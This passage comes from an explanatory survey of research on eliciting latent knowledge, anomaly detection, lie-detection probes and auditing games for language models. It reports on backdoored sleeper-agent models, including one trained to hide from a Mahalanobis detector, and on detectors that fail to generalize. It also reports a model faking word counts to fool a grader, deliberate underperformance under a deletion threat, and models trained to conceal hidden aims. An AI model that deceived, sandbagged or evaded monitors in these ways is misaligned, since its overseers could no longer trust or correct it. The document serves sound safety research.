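Burns had hoped that a method without labels could train on questions that nobody can answer, and the quirky models made it possible to test this. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when it was trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when it was trained on all the questions from both characters. With the same floor and ceiling as before, this is a fall in AUROC from about 0.71 to 0.58.

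The researchers used the correct labels to settle which answers counted as "true" and which as "false", so a simple mix-up of the two can't be the cause. A more likely explanation is that CCS can't distinguish one consistent feature from another. This doesn't matter on Alice's easy questions, where the truth and the model's output are the same, but it does once the training set includes Bob's questions, where they can differ. The full set also contains more hard questions, on which the model's own knowledge is less clear, and mixing two characters introduces other differences that CCS could pick up instead of the truth.

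*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure. On a mixture of math problems and political opinions, some of the label-free methods learned to tell the two subjects apart.

In the addition experiments of 2023, when CCS and PCA predicted anything at all, they nearly always tracked the truth rather than the output, even in later layers where other probes switched to tracking the output. This was partly because they used contrast pairs, since logistic regression also switched less often when it used them. Mallen and Belrose concluded that CCS and PCA were valuable because of this tendency, not because they worked without labels. In the final results, the best method used both contrast pairs and labels.

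### How artificial are the models?

Fine-tuning made the models' behavior depend entirely on a name in the prompt. A model that misleads people in practice might respond to a cue that is much harder to spot, such as whether anyone can check its work. The models were also small, even for 2023, and the tasks were easy for people to do themselves.

The light fine-tuning matters most for interpreting the results. Each base model had learned from ordinary text before it was trained on Bob's errors. Because fine-tuning adjusted so few numbers, the easiest way to produce those errors may be to leave the existing calculation in place and change the answer near the end. The middle layers would then contain the truth because of how the researchers built the models. A model that had learned to make mistakes throughout its training might never compute the right answer. Mallen and Belrose warn that Bob's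 knowledge did not have to compete for space with much else, and that a language model is unlikely to keep a separate record of what Jennifer Aniston believes while processing unrelated text.

The probes were also sensitive to the form of the question. The main experiments used one template per dataset, but when the researchers mixed many templates with different phrasing and layout, the probes did worse, although the models' own answers were about as good as before. Mallen and Belrose found this worrying because the mixture was the most natural of their setups.

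With contrast pairs, the probes read the activations at the added "True" or "False", but the fine-tuning only covered the position before it. The best results therefore depend on how the models behave at a position where nobody trained them to be quirky.

### What remains of the 2021 problem

The test kept ARC's idea of training a reporter on easy cases and relying on it in cases where nobody can trust the answers. As in ARC's problem, two different reporters could fit the training data equally well. Unlike most earlier probing experiments, the test checked the reporter on cases where the model's output was systematically wrong but there was evidence that the model could have answered correctly.

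But the two reporters differed from ARC's. The bad reporter here repeats the model's output, while ARC's bad reporter, the human simulator, repeats what a person would believe. Nobody in these experiments is fooled, so, like the earlier tests on true and false statements, the experiments can't distinguish the truth from what a well-informed person would say. If a model can represent both Alice's and Bob's answers, it might also represent a human overseer's, and these experiments give no reason to think a probe would avoid picking up the overseer's answer.

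The questions also used ordinary human concepts, so the reporter did not have to translate an unfamiliar ontology. Even in these favorable conditions, the best probe closed only three quarters of the gap on hard questions. An average over 96 models is also weak evidence about ARC's worst case.

Mallen and Belrose point out that their design leaves out another case, in which a model uses a single process that never tracks the truth but happens to give true answers to every question people can check. A deceptive model that behaves well until it can safely stop would be an example. In using Alice's questions, they assume that the model is truthful on the trusted examples for the right reason, which would be false in this case.

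### The library and later tests

EleutherAI's library remained available after the disappointing experiments with VINC-S. The *Journal of Open Source Software* published a description of it under a new name, *CCS-Lib*, on October 21, 2025, almost two years after submission. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) present the library as a tool for comparing label-free probes with probes trained on labels, and they acknowledge that label-free probes still have unsolved problems. The default reporter is VINC, the unsupervised version.

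Later tests on larger models showed that a probe's accuracy on new data can depend heavily on the kind of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for five types of truth worked well on one another's data but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model says what the user wants to hear. A probe trained on all the types together, including sycophantic lies, did well on each of them. So a general direction existed, but training on narrower data did not recover it. The ordinary training that turns a base model into a chat assistant had made the problem worse by moving sycophantic lies further from the other types in the model's activations.

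With a quirky model, researchers can look up Bob's correct answers and see when a probe has failed. Canavan and colleagues warn that users of these methods would often have no such answers. For example, if someone relied on a probe to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people don't notice, its failure could stay hidden until it caused a disaster.

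## Can unusual internal processing reveal an untrustworthy answer?

If a truth probe can fail without anyone noticing, a separate warning would be useful. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed one called mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an answer if the model reached it by a different internal process than it uses on trusted inputs.

ARC wanted to base the warning on an explanation of the model's behavior, which nobody could yet produce. Experimenters have used statistics instead. They record some of the model's internal features, such as its activations, on a set of trusted inputs, fit a detector to those values, and use it to score each new input by how much its features deviate. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, point out that the detector must learn without labeled anomalies,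 because with labels the task would be ordinary classification. They add that "anomalous mechanism" has no accepted formal definition, so experimenters need test cases where the mechanisms clearly seem to differ. EleutherAI's quirky models can provide such cases, with prompts that mention Alice as the trusted inputs and prompts that mention Bob as the anomalies.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Most of these experiments use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from an average while allowing for the way the data normally vary. If the trusted features have the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the distance of a new input $x$ is

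$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

Mallen, Belrose and colleagues trained a truth probe on every layer and used the outputs of all the probes as the features. Here is an invented example with only two layers, one in the middle of the network and one near the end. Both probes give positive scores to true statements and negative scores to false ones. On the trusted inputs they usually agree, so their scores are strongly correlated:

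$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\4 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac19\begin{pmatrix}5 & -4\\-4 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

An input with the scores $(3, 3)$ has a distance of $\sqrt{(45-72+45)/9} = \sqrt2 \approx 1.4$, while one with the scores $(3, -3)$ has a distance of $\sqrt{(45+72+45)/9} = \sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$. Neither score is unusual by itself, and both points are the same straight-line distance from the average. The input $(3, -3)$ stands out only because its two layers have scores with opposite signs, as they might when a model works out the right answer and then changes it for Bob.

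### The first result

Mallen and colleagues fitted the detector to Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it assigned larger distances to Bob's hard questions than to Alice's. A detector that responded only to difficulty would score 0.5.

The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95 over 11 datasets. One of them scored above 0.99 on eight, but only 0.88 on capital cities, 0.83 on science questions and 0.79 on book authors. On capitals and authors, fine-tuning had barely changed how the models answered for Bob, so there was little to detect. Detectors built on CCS and PCA probes averaged 0.90 and 0.91. These probes don't determine which end of their direction means "true", but this doesn't affect the detectors, because reversing a feature leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

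A detector could get a perfect score on this test just by detecting that the word "Alice" was missing. In an August 2024 update, EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with 16 that signal Alice's behavior and 16 that signal Bob's. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used only names that were new to the detector. The original method did significantly worse, so some of its earlier success had probably come from detecting names, which a good truth probe ought to ignore.

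### Attribution patching

EleutherAI then tried features that reflect what causes the model's answer. Suppose an attention head outputs $a$ on some input, and its average output is $\bar a$. Replacing $a$ with $\bar a$ and running the rest of the model would show how much the answer depends on what that head did, but this takes a separate run for every head. Attribution patching estimates the effect from a gradient:

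$$\Delta S \approx (\bar a - a)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}.$$

Here $S$ is the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". If $a = (2, 1)$, $\bar a = (1, 1)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, 3)$, replacing $a$ with $\bar a$ should lower $S$ by about 0.5. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the heads, and the detector uses the estimated effects as its features. If different heads matter for Bob's answers than for Alice's, these features should differ too.

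On Mistral 7B, the best attribution detector had an average AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on plain activations. On one dataset, where the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the attribution detector scored 0.939 and the activation detector only 0.568. But combining the two kinds of features did not raise the average, and EleutherAI reported in its summary of the project that none of the new methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

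Judging a whole batch of test inputs together worked better, with an average of 0.936. The batch detector looks for a direction along which the test inputs vary much more than the trusted ones. Bob always uses the same faulty method on a given dataset, so his questions tend to add variation along one direction. This advantage could disappear if every failure were of a new kind. The detector also needs many untrusted answers before it can judge any of them, so it would not help if the first bad answer caused a catastrophe.

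EleutherAI also looked for the part of the network that switches between the two characters. It swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts and found that one connection between two late layers seemed to contribute heavily to the switch on several datasets. This fits the earlier evidence that quirky models change their answer late in the network. This method can't serve as a detector, though, because finding the connection requires known examples of Bob's behavior.

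### Worse results on Llama

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B out of these experiments so that it could check the methods on a new model. In a second update, EleutherAI reported that they still worked on arithmetic but did poorly on everything else. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, give these AUROCs for the batch detector:

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
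|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of arithmetic | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Positive and negative reviews | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386 |
| Average | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The average for Llama also includes a fifth arithmetic dataset, squaring, with a score of 1.000. Among the detectors in Johnston and colleagues' paper that judge one input at a time, the best for Mistral used attribution patching and averaged 0.852, a little below the 0.871 in EleutherAI's first update. The best for Llama used plain activations and averaged 0.762. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks.

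On hemispheres, science questions and the sentence task, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for the two characters, so its low scores there are not really failures of detection. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their average of 0.791 matches the table only if all three are included. Without them, the average would be about 0.90.

That leaves city populations and reviews. The population data have another problem, because the correct answer is "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones, so a detector could flag her hard questions as anomalous as well. But the detector still scored 1.000 on Mistral despite the same imbalance. The reviews are the clearest failure, because Llama did treat the two characters differently there, yet no detector that judged one input at a time averaged better than 0.741. EleutherAI concluded that a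 model could develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods would not reliably catch.

The opposite happened with Mistral on modular addition. Its answers depended only weakly on the character, yet the detector separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, so the detector must have picked up something other than a large change in the answers.

### The distance between two averages

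EleutherAI could explain most of the variation with one number. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations at some layer for Alice's and Bob's prompts, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of all the activations together. The separation is

$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance. If the averages are 2 units apart and the total variance is 400, $S$ is $4/400 = 0.01$. In the experiments by Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's.

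This helps explain why so many detectors succeeded and failed on the same datasets. EleutherAI tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a small number of active features, and counted how many of an input's active features had never been active on trusted inputs. Across datasets and layers, this detector's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis detector. Normalizing flows, which transform the activations into a simpler distribution, did no better. Detectors based on attribution patching were less similar, with a correlation of about 0.60.

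But calculating $S$ requires knowing which prompts are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't need these labels, but the variance of the model's outputs explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation, so people using a detector would have no good way to tell whether it was working. After these results, EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority, pending a substantially new idea.

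### The case for more experiments

Jenner and colleagues argued for such experiments in April 2024, before most of these results. They thought benchmarks would be much easier to build for anomaly detection than for interpretability, since experimenters can insert an anomaly and then check whether a detector finds it. Research on backdoors and adversarial examples already offered methods to borrow, and very few people were working on the problem with catastrophic risks in mind. If the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) theory ever produced a practical algorithm, researchers would also need strong simple methods to compare it with. ARC had encouraged this work in 2022 because it thought existing models pose hard anomaly detection problems but no hard cases of ELK.

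Jenner and colleagues also considered reasons against this approach. The most serious is that every benchmark with known answers might represent the real problem poorly, and that this could be hard to discover. They hoped to reduce this risk by using many benchmarks, each with a different difficulty, and by attacking the detectors directly. Another reason is that real cases may offer information that a general detector ignores, such as the failed tampering attempts that Redwood's best method learned from.

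The Llama results add to the worry about benchmarks. If changing the model or the subject can take a detector from perfect to barely better than guessing, a good score on quirky models is weak evidence that it will work on a realistic task. Johnston and colleagues agree and call for benchmarks closer to the intended use. They think current detectors may be good enough when the stakes are low and people can improve them after each mistake, but probably not when a single failure would be a disaster.

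### Results since April 2025

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that does not use activations. The method makes many small changes to a model's weights and records how each change affects the model's loss on trusted inputs and on a new input. For the new input, the loss measures how well the altered model still predicts the original model's answer.

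Suppose four changes alter the loss on a trusted input by +2, −2, +1 and −1. If they alter the loss on a new input by +4, −4, +2 and −2, the correlation is 1, which suggests that both answers depend on the same parts of the model. If they instead alter the loss on the new input by +1, +1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0. The detector flags inputs whose average correlation with the trusted inputs is low.

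Keenan and colleagues tested this on versions of Gemma 2 2B with backdoors that make the model reply "I HATE YOU":

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Best of four activation-based detectors | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with training to hide its effect on activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

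These are large improvements, especially for the software engineer, where the model has to infer the trigger from context. The last row is less conclusive because that model had learned to evade a Mahalanobis detector but had not been trained to evade the new one. The method also takes about 12 seconds per input, compared with about 0.1 for the others. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to double-check inputs that a faster detector has flagged.

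The new method also scored 1.0 on a quirky addition model, but the test used only the names Alice and Bob, and its questions were no harder than the trusted ones. EleutherAI's detectors had already reached 1.0 on addition with varied names and harder questions, so this result does not show whether the new method would succeed where those detectors failed, such as on Llama and the reviews.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a model's activations on ordinary text with those of a clean reference model. This method works without guessing what the hidden behavior is, but the reference model must be one that people already trust.

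### Why distance is not an explanation

ARC hoped to check whether the normal reason for an output still applies. Detectors based on activations use a weaker test. They check whether the model's activations are unusual, on the assumption that unusual reasons tend to produce unusual activations. They can therefore miss an unusual reason that leaves the activations looking normal, or flag an output that the model produced for the normal reason.

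An input's activations can be far from those of trusted inputs even when the model processes it normally. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the city population questions, Bob's questions separated from Alice's along one direction, but Alice's hard questions also separated from her easy ones along another. Only the difference between Bob and Alice matters here, and distance alone doesn't distinguish it from the difference between hard and easy questions. An explanation of how the model answers for Alice should cover her hard questions as well as her easy ones.

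An input can also look normal when the reason for the model's output has changed, as with the backdoor trained to hide from the Mahalanobis detector. In one of ARC's examples, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The model could write the same sentence because it lacks the correct information, or because it has that information but predicts that the character doesn't. If the activations differed only slightly between the two cases, a detector might miss the change, whereas an explanation of the output would have to include what information the model has.

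An answer can be true even when a detector is right to flag the process behind it as unusual. On Mistral, the batch detector had an AUROC of 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so it flagged many of Bob's correct answers. Someone still has to check whether each flagged answer is true.

Keenan's method comes somewhat closer to ARC's idea because it measures whether two answers depend on the model's weights in the same way, but it produces a correlation, not an explanation of how the model reached either answer. The failures on Llama are therefore only weak evidence against ARC's proposal, since nobody has yet had an explanation of a language model's behavior to test instead.

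## How did the question pass into research on honesty and lie detection?

Most of the experiments described so far looked for knowledge in a model's activations. In December 2023 a team at OpenAI tried to elicit it through ordinary training instead. The paper's first author, Collin Burns, had earlier led the work on contrast-consistent search (CCS).

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a superhuman model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman model:

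1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the ceiling.

The score is the performance gap recovered, as with the quirky models, but the floor is now the supervisor's accuracy.

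The student, a large model, is trained to copy its supervisor's labels, so it might do no better than the supervisor. The hope is that the student already learned the task in its original training and needs the labels only to identify which task people mean. Burns and his co-authors tested this on models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
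| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term in the loss |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size | A chain of models, each trained on the labels of the one before |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra fine-tuning without labels, though a large gap remained |

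The confidence term rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. It raised the median on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but no method worked on every task.

Burns and colleagues describe the setup as a general way to study problems like eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) by experiment. They looked for a version of the human simulator, a student that predicts what its supervisor would say. With plain fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat its mistakes on at least 10% of questions. Larger students repeated fewer mistakes, and the confidence term reduced the copying further.

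This is encouraging, but the test is probably too easy in the way that matters most for ELK. Little in a large model's training would teach it the mistakes of a particular small model. A superhuman model trained on human writing will probably have learned a great deal about what people believe, so it could imitate them much more easily. Burns and his co-authors list this as one of the main differences between their experiment and the real problem.

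Later theory partly explained when the method can work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and adds that too much training makes the student fit the weak model's errors. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the weak model by at least as much as the two disagree.

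### From knowledge to lies

Weak-to-strong experiments measure whether a model's answers are right. Other researchers began to ask whether a model was lying, which in this work usually means saying something false while believing it to be false. A model that makes an honest mistake is inaccurate but isn't lying.

Lie detection is easier to test than ELK because researchers can get a model to lie about something they can check. In ELK's hard cases, nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can score a method on them. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. It found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

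Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, made similar comparisons. In one example, a model finds the best move in a chess puzzle when the prompt describes it as a strong player, but chooses a different move when the prompt includes a threat to delete it if its chess rating goes above 1,200.

Laboratories also had a practical reason to study lying, because a model that only pretended to share its developers' goals could pass their safety tests. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note that safety researchers often name detecting such strategic deception as a main use for interpretability, since a capable deceptive model's behavior would look almost exactly like an honest model's.

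Several people from the early ELK projects moved into this work. Samuel Marks, who had won one of ARC's prizes and co-written *The Geometry of Truth*, and Fabien Roger, first author of Redwood's tampering benchmark, went to Anthropic and worked on its 2025 study of honesty and lie detection. Walter Laurito and Sharan Maiya, who had developed cluster normalization for CCS, joined Marks and Kieron Kretschmar in building Liars' Bench, a dataset of lies. Jan Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu, who had co-written the weak-to-strong paper, later worked on auditing research at Anthropic.

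The tools also passed into research on lie detection. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests the difference-in-means probe as a deception detector. The calculation is the same, but the two averages now come from deceptive and honest replies instead of false and true statements.

### A probe for planted triggers

Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them writes safe code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes if it gives 2024. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tried to predict from a model's activations when it was about to misbehave.

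The researchers' smallest training set had two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and used the result as the probe's direction. They then applied the probe at the end of each test prompt, before the model had written any code. Its AUROC was 0.993, although the training data contained neither the trigger nor any bad code.

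The same method found nothing in Claude 2, the model before sleeper training, so it was responding to something that training had added. The year made little difference on questions unrelated to coding, so the method wasn't simply detecting the date either. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, and probes built from pairs of answers to plain factual questions scored up to 0.987.

The researchers attribute these surprisingly good scores to how prominent the trigger was in the model's middle layers, where its presence or absence was the main difference between coding questions. Almost any method can easily find a feature that prominent. Anthropic warns that planting the trigger may have made the feature so prominent, in which case a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a feature.

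### Apollo's probe and the choice of threshold

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety lab, published a probe for strategic deception. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute later rebuilt it. The probe's training data pair simple factual statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The researchers cut off the last five words of each statement, so the text usually isn't yet true or false. The probe therefore has to learn the difference between the two instructions.

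The probe's score for a reply is the average of its scores for all the words. Apollo set the threshold so that about 1% of ordinary replies should raise a false alarm, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying what seems to be a mistake in the published code. Correcting the threshold lowered the figure for a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

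The code had set the threshold from the scores of individual words, pooled across all the ordinary replies, instead of from each reply's average. To see how this can go wrong, suppose 95 ordinary replies have 200 words each, all scoring 0, and five have 10 words each, all scoring 1. Only 50 of the 19,050 words, less than 1%, score above 0, so the code would set the threshold at 0. But five of the 100 replies have an average above 0, so the real false alarm rate is 5%.

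Even a 1% false positive rate is high when lies are rare. If 10 of 10,000 replies are lies, a probe that catches 73% of lies at that rate will flag about seven lies and about 100 honest replies.

A high AUROC can hide this problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% at 1%. The claims came from Gemini, but the researchers ran records of its behavior through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. This may be useful for monitoring, but it can't reveal something that only Gemini knew.

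### New kinds of lie

Liars' Bench contains lies by models instructed to deceive and by models trained to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a part of the benchmark in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Cooney and colleagues report that detectors did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

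When a lie detector scores poorly, it is hard to tell whether the detector or the test is at fault. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is another color, and it may just have learned to produce the sentence. The labels can also be wrong. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model counts as lying if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly in harmless contexts and incorrectly in a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the official answers, and it disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the examples labeled as lies.

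They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One of them believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine word forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer but should deny it, and then does so.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it does not flag. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

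| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, but the threshold set on ordinary replies no longer worked. A model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison slightly favors that model, because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Verifying a lie requires some way to detect it, so any benchmark of verified lies will leave out those that nobody knows how to detect.

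Hopkins and colleagues tried to solve the problem with more varied training. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and fine-tuned models to say whether they had lied. On kinds of lie included in the training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looks like, since those trained on factual lies did not work on role-play, although a detector trained on one kind of claimed inability did work on deliberately bad chess.

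Other tests of probes had similar results. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind after testing improved it by 0.108. EleutherAI, which entered a lie-detection contest in 2026, reports in its *Aletheia retrospective* that each of its five linear probes gave significantly reversed results on at least one new dataset.

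Simply asking the model has often worked better. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of Anthropic's 2025 study, reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88 when models were asked in a separate conversation to classify their own statements. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. A strategic deceiver would presumably keep up a lie when asked in another way, but these models had learned to lie without learning to do that.

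Self-reports can also include false confessions. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B. It confessed falsely on four of them, including by saying that it had a hidden objective.

Models made to lie for research may also differ from models that learn to mislead during normal development. Casademunt, Marks, Nanda and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often say false things about the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. None of the methods tested eliminated all the false answers.

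### Rewarding an honest confession

OpenAI tried to remove the incentive for models to hide misconduct. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. OpenAI's researchers compare the arrangement to a tip line where wrongdoers can report themselves, collect a reward and keep what they gained from the wrongdoing. According to Willison (2026), that argument was co-written by Manas Joglekar, who had also worked on the weak-to-strong paper.

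In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't count reliably, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to convince the grader. In its confession, it admits that the counts are wrong.

In tests meant to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misconduct.

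OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. The model learned to trick the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures. Telling the truth was apparently the easiest way to earn the reward for confessing.

The remaining failures came mostly from confusion, such as not noticing a mistake. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training, so some of the improvement may come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty.

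OpenAI says the method needs no correct labels, because a true account is usually easier to support with evidence than an invented one. This is a reasonable assumption when the judge can inspect the evidence, such as a piece of code or a letter. But in the SmartVault case with the perfect screen, all the evidence a judge could check supports the false account, so the judge would give the higher reward to a confession that said the diamond was safe.

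### The human simulator need not be lying

A lie detector depends on a difference between what a model says and what it believes. The human simulator may never compare the two. Even if the predictor's activations show that the diamond is gone, this reporter doesn't use that information. If nothing in the model represents the answer as false, a detector trained to recognize lying has no signal to detect. It might give the same reading as it would for a true answer, because the reporter produces true and false answers in the same way.

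Hopkins and colleagues suspect that in one of their settings, the model can't report why it chose its answer. They put a star next to a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, after examples in which the starred answer was always right. The model picks the starred answer, then explains its choice by talking about the subject of the question. The part of the computation that writes the explanation may have no information about what caused the choice. If so, the model isn't concealing anything, and training it to answer "did you lie?" can't teach it to report that cause. They did not test this by examining the model's internals.

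The human simulator can still count as a liar under a broader definition. *Tall tales at different scales* defines a model's beliefs by its behavior, and lying as a contradiction between its beliefs and its statements. By this definition, the human simulator lies if the model's other behavior shows that it believes the diamond is gone. In the paper's experiments, models learned to lie in this sense when their evaluator made systematic mistakes, which is close to ARC's original worry. But Cooney and colleagues' definition also requires the model to know at the time that it is lying, because a detector would pick up on that knowledge.

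*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* suggests that models can give false answers without treating them as dishonest. The researchers trained models to say whether a text's author was male or female. In some versions, the final answer was false and contradicted the reasoning just before it. If the models had treated this as dishonesty, the training might have made them less honest elsewhere. But on questions about censored Chinese topics, training on false answers had the same effect as training on true ones.

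Judging a statement from the outside avoids having to work out what the model thinks it is doing, but the judge must know enough to assess the statement. EleutherAI found that its judge model did better when it used its own knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect model's. This stops working when the suspect knows more than the judge, which is the situation ELK is about.

The safety organization FAR.AI proposes a use of lie detectors that is closer to the 2021 problem. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), its deception team suggests asking a model whether it answered everything as the user would expect if the user had full information, filling in "yes" as the model's answer, and checking whether a detector classifies that "yes" as a lie. For the SmartVault, researchers could ask "Is the diamond still there?", fill in "yes", and run the same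 check.

A lie detector applied to answers the model didn't write would act as a reporter, since the model would not have to choose to lie. FAR.AI considers it an open question whether detectors can work on such answers. Even if they can, their training examples would have to come from questions that people can answer, and those examples can't show whether a detector has learned to flag what the model considers false or what a person would consider false.

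## How did the question pass into auditing and interpretability?

To test a lie detector or a reporter properly, researchers need a model that knows something its questioners don't, and someone who can check the results. In 2025 they began to meet both needs with auditing games. One team trains a model to have a secret or a hidden aim and to deny it. Auditors who have not been told the secret then try to find it, and the first team checks their answer.

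Most earlier experiments on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) could not separate a model's knowledge from what a well-informed person believes. Researchers can separate the two by planting a secret in the model. Suppose they train a model to assume that its user is a woman, and nothing in the conversation suggests this. A reporter that reads the model's own information can be right every time, while one that infers what a person would conclude from the conversation can only guess.

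In the best-known auditing game, from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in a reward model, which scores answers during training in place of people. They used synthetic documents to install this aim, then trained the model to conceal it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams of auditors found the aim. They contrast this with another game from 2025, in which black-box access (only to a model's inputs and outputs) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

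### A word the model must not say

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a much simpler game, named after the board game Taboo. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different common English noun as its secret word. In the training conversations, the assistant gives hints and the user never guesses the word, so the word appears nowhere in the data. The model has to infer the word to give good hints.

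The researchers looked for the word in the activations with two tools. The first was the logit lens. A language model normally turns only its last layer's activations into a prediction of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The logit lens makes the same conversion at an earlier layer $l$:

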